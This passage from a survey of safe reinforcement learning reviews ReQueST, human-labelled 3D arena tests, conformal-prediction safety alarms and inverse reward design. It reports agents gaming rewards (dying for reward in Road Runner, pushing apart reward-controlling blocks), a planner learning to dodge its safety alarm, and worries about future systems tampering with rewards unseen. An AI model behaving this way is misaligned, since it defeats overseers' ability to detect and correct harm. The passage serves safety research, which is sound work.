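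Xie and colleagues warn that if irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as reversible and delay the call for help. In the maze, the classifier made the opposite error and treated everything away from the route to the goal as irreversible, including safe places. This helped the agent by giving it less to explore, but it would have been a problem if the next task had required reaching one of those places.

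### Judging behaviour that never happened

A person can also label dangerous behaviour that exists only in a simulation. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. It learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour, then generates imaginary trajectories, which a person labels step by step as good, unsafe or neutral. It trains several neural networks to predict these labels. The agent plans its actions with the learned model and the predicted rewards.

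ReQueST doesn't generate the trajectories at random. It searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the learned model, and J(τ) is one of four measures of how useful a label would be:

- how much the networks disagree about the trajectory
- how high its predicted reward is, which reveals bad behaviour that the networks mistake for good
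- how low its predicted reward is, which produces more examples of unsafe states
- how different it is from trajectories that already have labels

The second measure helps with the problem in Road Runner, where the agent found a way to earn reward by dying, which the blocker missed. ReQueST looks for such mistakes before the agent acts, and the person can keep correcting them until the imagined behaviour looks right.

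In one test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. During training it started far from the trap, so methods that used only real trajectories never learned about it. When the agent later started near the trap, those methods failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state in the test data, and its agent never entered the trap. The labels came from simulated users and were always correct.

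The weight λ sets how realistic the imagined trajectories must be. Reddy and colleagues found that a low value was essential in the trap test, because a realistic trajectory from the usual starting point would rarely reach the trap. In a car-racing game, strictly realistic trajectories worked best, because people can find strange images hard to judge.

The trap test was also easy for the generator. A state was just a position on a map, so ReQueST could query any position without an image of it. In another test, on handwritten digits, the classifier had to recognise 0 to 4 after training in an environment that contained only 5 to 9. The image generator could produce the missing digits because the researchers had trained it on all ten. They could not train a generator on examples from a laboratory that no one has entered.

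### The test with human labellers

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people in a three-dimensional world. The agent had to eat up to three apples in an arena without walls, where it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena as safely as they could, producing about ten million frames for the model of the environment. One contractor then spent ten hours judging imaginary video clips, drawing a curve for each clip instead of choosing labels. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and went below zero near the edge.

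The contractor first judged 500 clips of random behaviour. After training on these, ReQueST generated 200 more clips, half with very high predicted rewards and half with very low ones. The researchers also added a programmed bonus for eating an apple, because the curves alone would have rewarded the agent for standing next to one.

ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent. All of its training falls came from the contractors who were exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge, but it then ate all three apples, compared with an average of two for the ReQueST agent.

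When Rahtz and colleagues repeated the process without the contractors' falls in the data, the agent was about as safe as before. People could mark the approach to the edge as bad, so the model of the environment didn't have to show a fall. But some dangers have no visible approach. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where one movement of the gripper can turn a safe state into a broken cup. They suggest training the model on plastic cups, in the hope that it will predict what happens to porcelain ones.

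In a second version of the arena, two blocks controlled the reward signal, which increased as they moved further apart. A standard agent pushed them apart and ignored the apples. ReQueST was the only method that learned the task, because its reward came from the contractor's judgments and the contractor had marked the blocks as dangerous. It still touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the first arena, since they were on the way to the apples.

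ReQueST can help with catastrophes nobody has labelled, as long as the learned model can depict them. A careful person watching the world model's video of a car jumping out of a forbidden rectangle would have labelled the car's final state safe. More labels on such videos would not correct the model. Collecting more real trajectories might, but that would again take effort and involve some of the danger. Rahtz and colleagues also point out that not every task allows many people to share the exploration. For example, only a few experts could safely explore what a helicopter can do.

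### An alarm with a known miss rate

Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, designed a warning system whose user chooses in advance what share of future errors it may miss. It works in four steps:

1. A person watches a robot that follows a fixed policy and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The last state of each stopped run is an error state.
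2. For each of the N error states, the system calculates the distance to the nearest other error state.
3. It sorts these distances and picks the k-th smallest, where k is (N + 1) × (1 - ε), rounded up, and ε is the acceptable miss rate. This distance is the alarm radius.
4. In use, the alarm sounds whenever the robot's state is within this radius of any recorded error state.

With 25 error states and a miss rate of 20%, k is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, which rounds up to 21. If the next error comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 26 when we sort them by how isolated they are. The chance that it falls within the alarm radius is therefore at least 21/26, or 81%. This kind of argument, called conformal prediction, holds for any shape of dangerous region, even with a poor measure of distance.

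A poor distance measure causes more false alarms. The guarantee limits only missed errors, so even an alarm that always sounds would satisfy it. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, so the alarm sounds mainly when the robot's state resembles the errors more than the safe runs.

With N recorded errors, the miss rate can go no lower than 1/(N + 1), which is 3.8% for 25 errors. A miss rate of 0.1% takes 999 errors. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of errors the person might have recorded, so a particular alarm can have a higher miss rate. It also only covers warning by the time the person would have stopped the robot, which may be too late to brake. Feldman and colleagues suggest marking a state from several steps earlier, which resembles the fear radius.

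One test of the alarm used a simulated camera drone that had to fly through a gate. A researcher watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed about to miss the gate. Across 20 random splits of these flights, each using 30 stopped flights to build the alarm, the alarm's average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit for every limit tested.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires future errors to come from the same source as the recorded ones. Suppose ε is 5%, and a fifth of the errors in use are of a kind that the person never recorded. The alarm may miss all of the new kind and 5% of the others, or 24% in total. Feldman and colleagues also derive a general bound for any change in conditions. It uses the total variation distance d between the old and new errors, which is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap:

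miss rate ≤ ε + (N / (N + 1)) × (2d - d²)

In this example, with 25 recorded errors and d = 0.2, the bound is 40%. It is looser than the direct calculation because it must hold for every possible kind of change.

The guarantee still holds after some changes, such as when the robot starts further from the obstacles but makes the same mistakes near them. Feldman and colleagues varied how often a simulated drone started on each side of a room with pillars. When the recordings contained no flights from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as flights from that side became more common in use. When a quarter of the recorded errors came from that side, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often the drone started there. A few examples of each kind of error can therefore be more useful than many examples of the most common kind.

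The guarantee also fails if the robot learns to avoid the alarm, because the remaining errors then all lie outside the alarm region and go undetected. In one simulation, a drone without protection collided in 52% of flights. When its planner had to stay out of the alarm region, it still collided in 32%, mostly at the corners of obstacles. Feldman and colleagues reduced collisions to 14% by leaving the planner unchanged until its plan entered the region, and then steering the drone towards a recorded safe flight.

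An agent that keeps learning, as in Road Runner, keeps causing the same problem. Someone would have to record new errors after each substantial change in its behaviour, and the agent might change again in the meantime.

The method offers a way to handle disagreement between overseers. The designer can build a separate alarm from each person's stops and check how many of the other person's error states it covers. If the coverage is poor, the two people probably disagree about what is unsafe. The designer can keep both alarms and stop the robot when either sounds, which preserves the guarantee for both people. The combined alarm is at least as strict as the stricter person, so it may stop the robot very often.

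### Treating the unknown as dangerous

An agent can also be cautious without any new labels. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who writes a reward for one environment and then sends the robot into another. In the paper's example, the designer tests the robot on grass and dirt paths and doesn't think of lava. A robot that optimises the reward as written may drive into lava, because the reward doesn't penalise it.

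Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to e^(β·V)

Here V is the true reward that a robot would earn in the designer's environment by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards that make V high. That environment had no lava, so V is the same whether the designer hates lava or loves it. The written reward is therefore no evidence of which is true, and the robot should remain uncertain. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same assumption about designers.

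Uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose it has to take a parcel to a room behind the laboratory. Going through the laboratory gives a reward of -1 plus an unknown amount for whatever is on the floor, and going around gives -3. If the unknown amount is equally likely to be +100 or -100, the route through the laboratory averages -1, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise its reward in the worst case, which is -101 through the laboratory, so it goes around.

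In simple grid worlds, this approach reliably kept the robot out of lava. It also helped when the robot had no category for lava and received only raw sensor readings. Results were much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier had to put lava into one of these categories, which could discard the evidence that the square was unusual.

Worst-case planning avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would stay away from an unexpected pot of gold. A second drawback is that worst-case planning needs a reference point, because rewards only have meaning relative to each other. If the designer gives the starting state a fixed value of zero, a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. Staying put is sensible if the robot is delivering a parcel but may be harmful if it is delivering medicine.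 In their tests, a reference based on typical behaviour in the designer's environment worked best, probably because the new environment still offered routes much like the old ones.

Constraint inference can be cautious in a similar way. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose how confident to be in the learned constraint. Liu and colleagues explain that the method uses a quantile of the estimated distribution of permissibility, so if two actions have the same average, the one with the wider range of plausible values counts as less permissible. The confidence still depends on the model of how the demonstrator chooses.

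Safety filters apply the same idea to images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise failures in a world model's internal representation. It then uses the world model to estimate which states make failure inevitable, and replaces actions that would lead to them. Such a filter relies on the world model's predictions even where they are unreliable. Seo and colleagues point out that it can therefore miss known kinds of failure as well as new ones. Their own filter also counts unfamiliar states as failures, so it turns the robot back while it can still return to familiar ones. The drawback, as with the 2026 filter that has a formal limit on missed hazards, is that it intervenes more often.

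All of these methods need some sign that a state is unfamiliar. They can keep the robot out of a strange-looking laboratory, but they may miss a heavier load in the same corridor if the robot can't measure the load's weight.

### When the person cannot recognise the harm

A mentor, a judge of imagined clips and a person with a stop button all have to recognise danger. Copying their judgement more accurately doesn't help with dangers they can't recognise. If an overseer recognises 90% of harmful trips, and an alarm catches 95% of the trips the overseer would have stopped, the alarm catches 85.5% of harmful trips. Improving the alarm to 99% raises this to 89.1%, and a perfect copy of the overseer would still miss 10%.

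Rahtz and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people can recognise unsafe states in the tasks of their time, but that this may be too strong an assumption for future systems. A contractor could easily see the agent in their arena bump into a block, but they are especially concerned that a more capable system might tamper with its reward in ways no observer would notice. They call for research on helping people supervise such systems, for example by having AI systems debate each other before a human judge.

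A robot that is cautious about unfamiliar states depends less on the overseer, because it can avoid the laboratory without anyone knowing what is wrong there. But this works only if the harm comes with something unusual that the robot can detect. If a spill looks like an ordinary wet floor, neither the robot nor the overseer has a reason to stop.

Better measurements can help with that. Feldman and colleagues note that labels can come from information that is available during trials but not in normal use. For the delivery robot, someone could put a harmless dye on the laboratory floor and check the next room for traces after each trip. They could then label trips as catastrophic even if they looked safe on video, and the robot could learn to avoid them or carry a sensor that detects the chemical. But someone has to suspect contamination before they can test for it.
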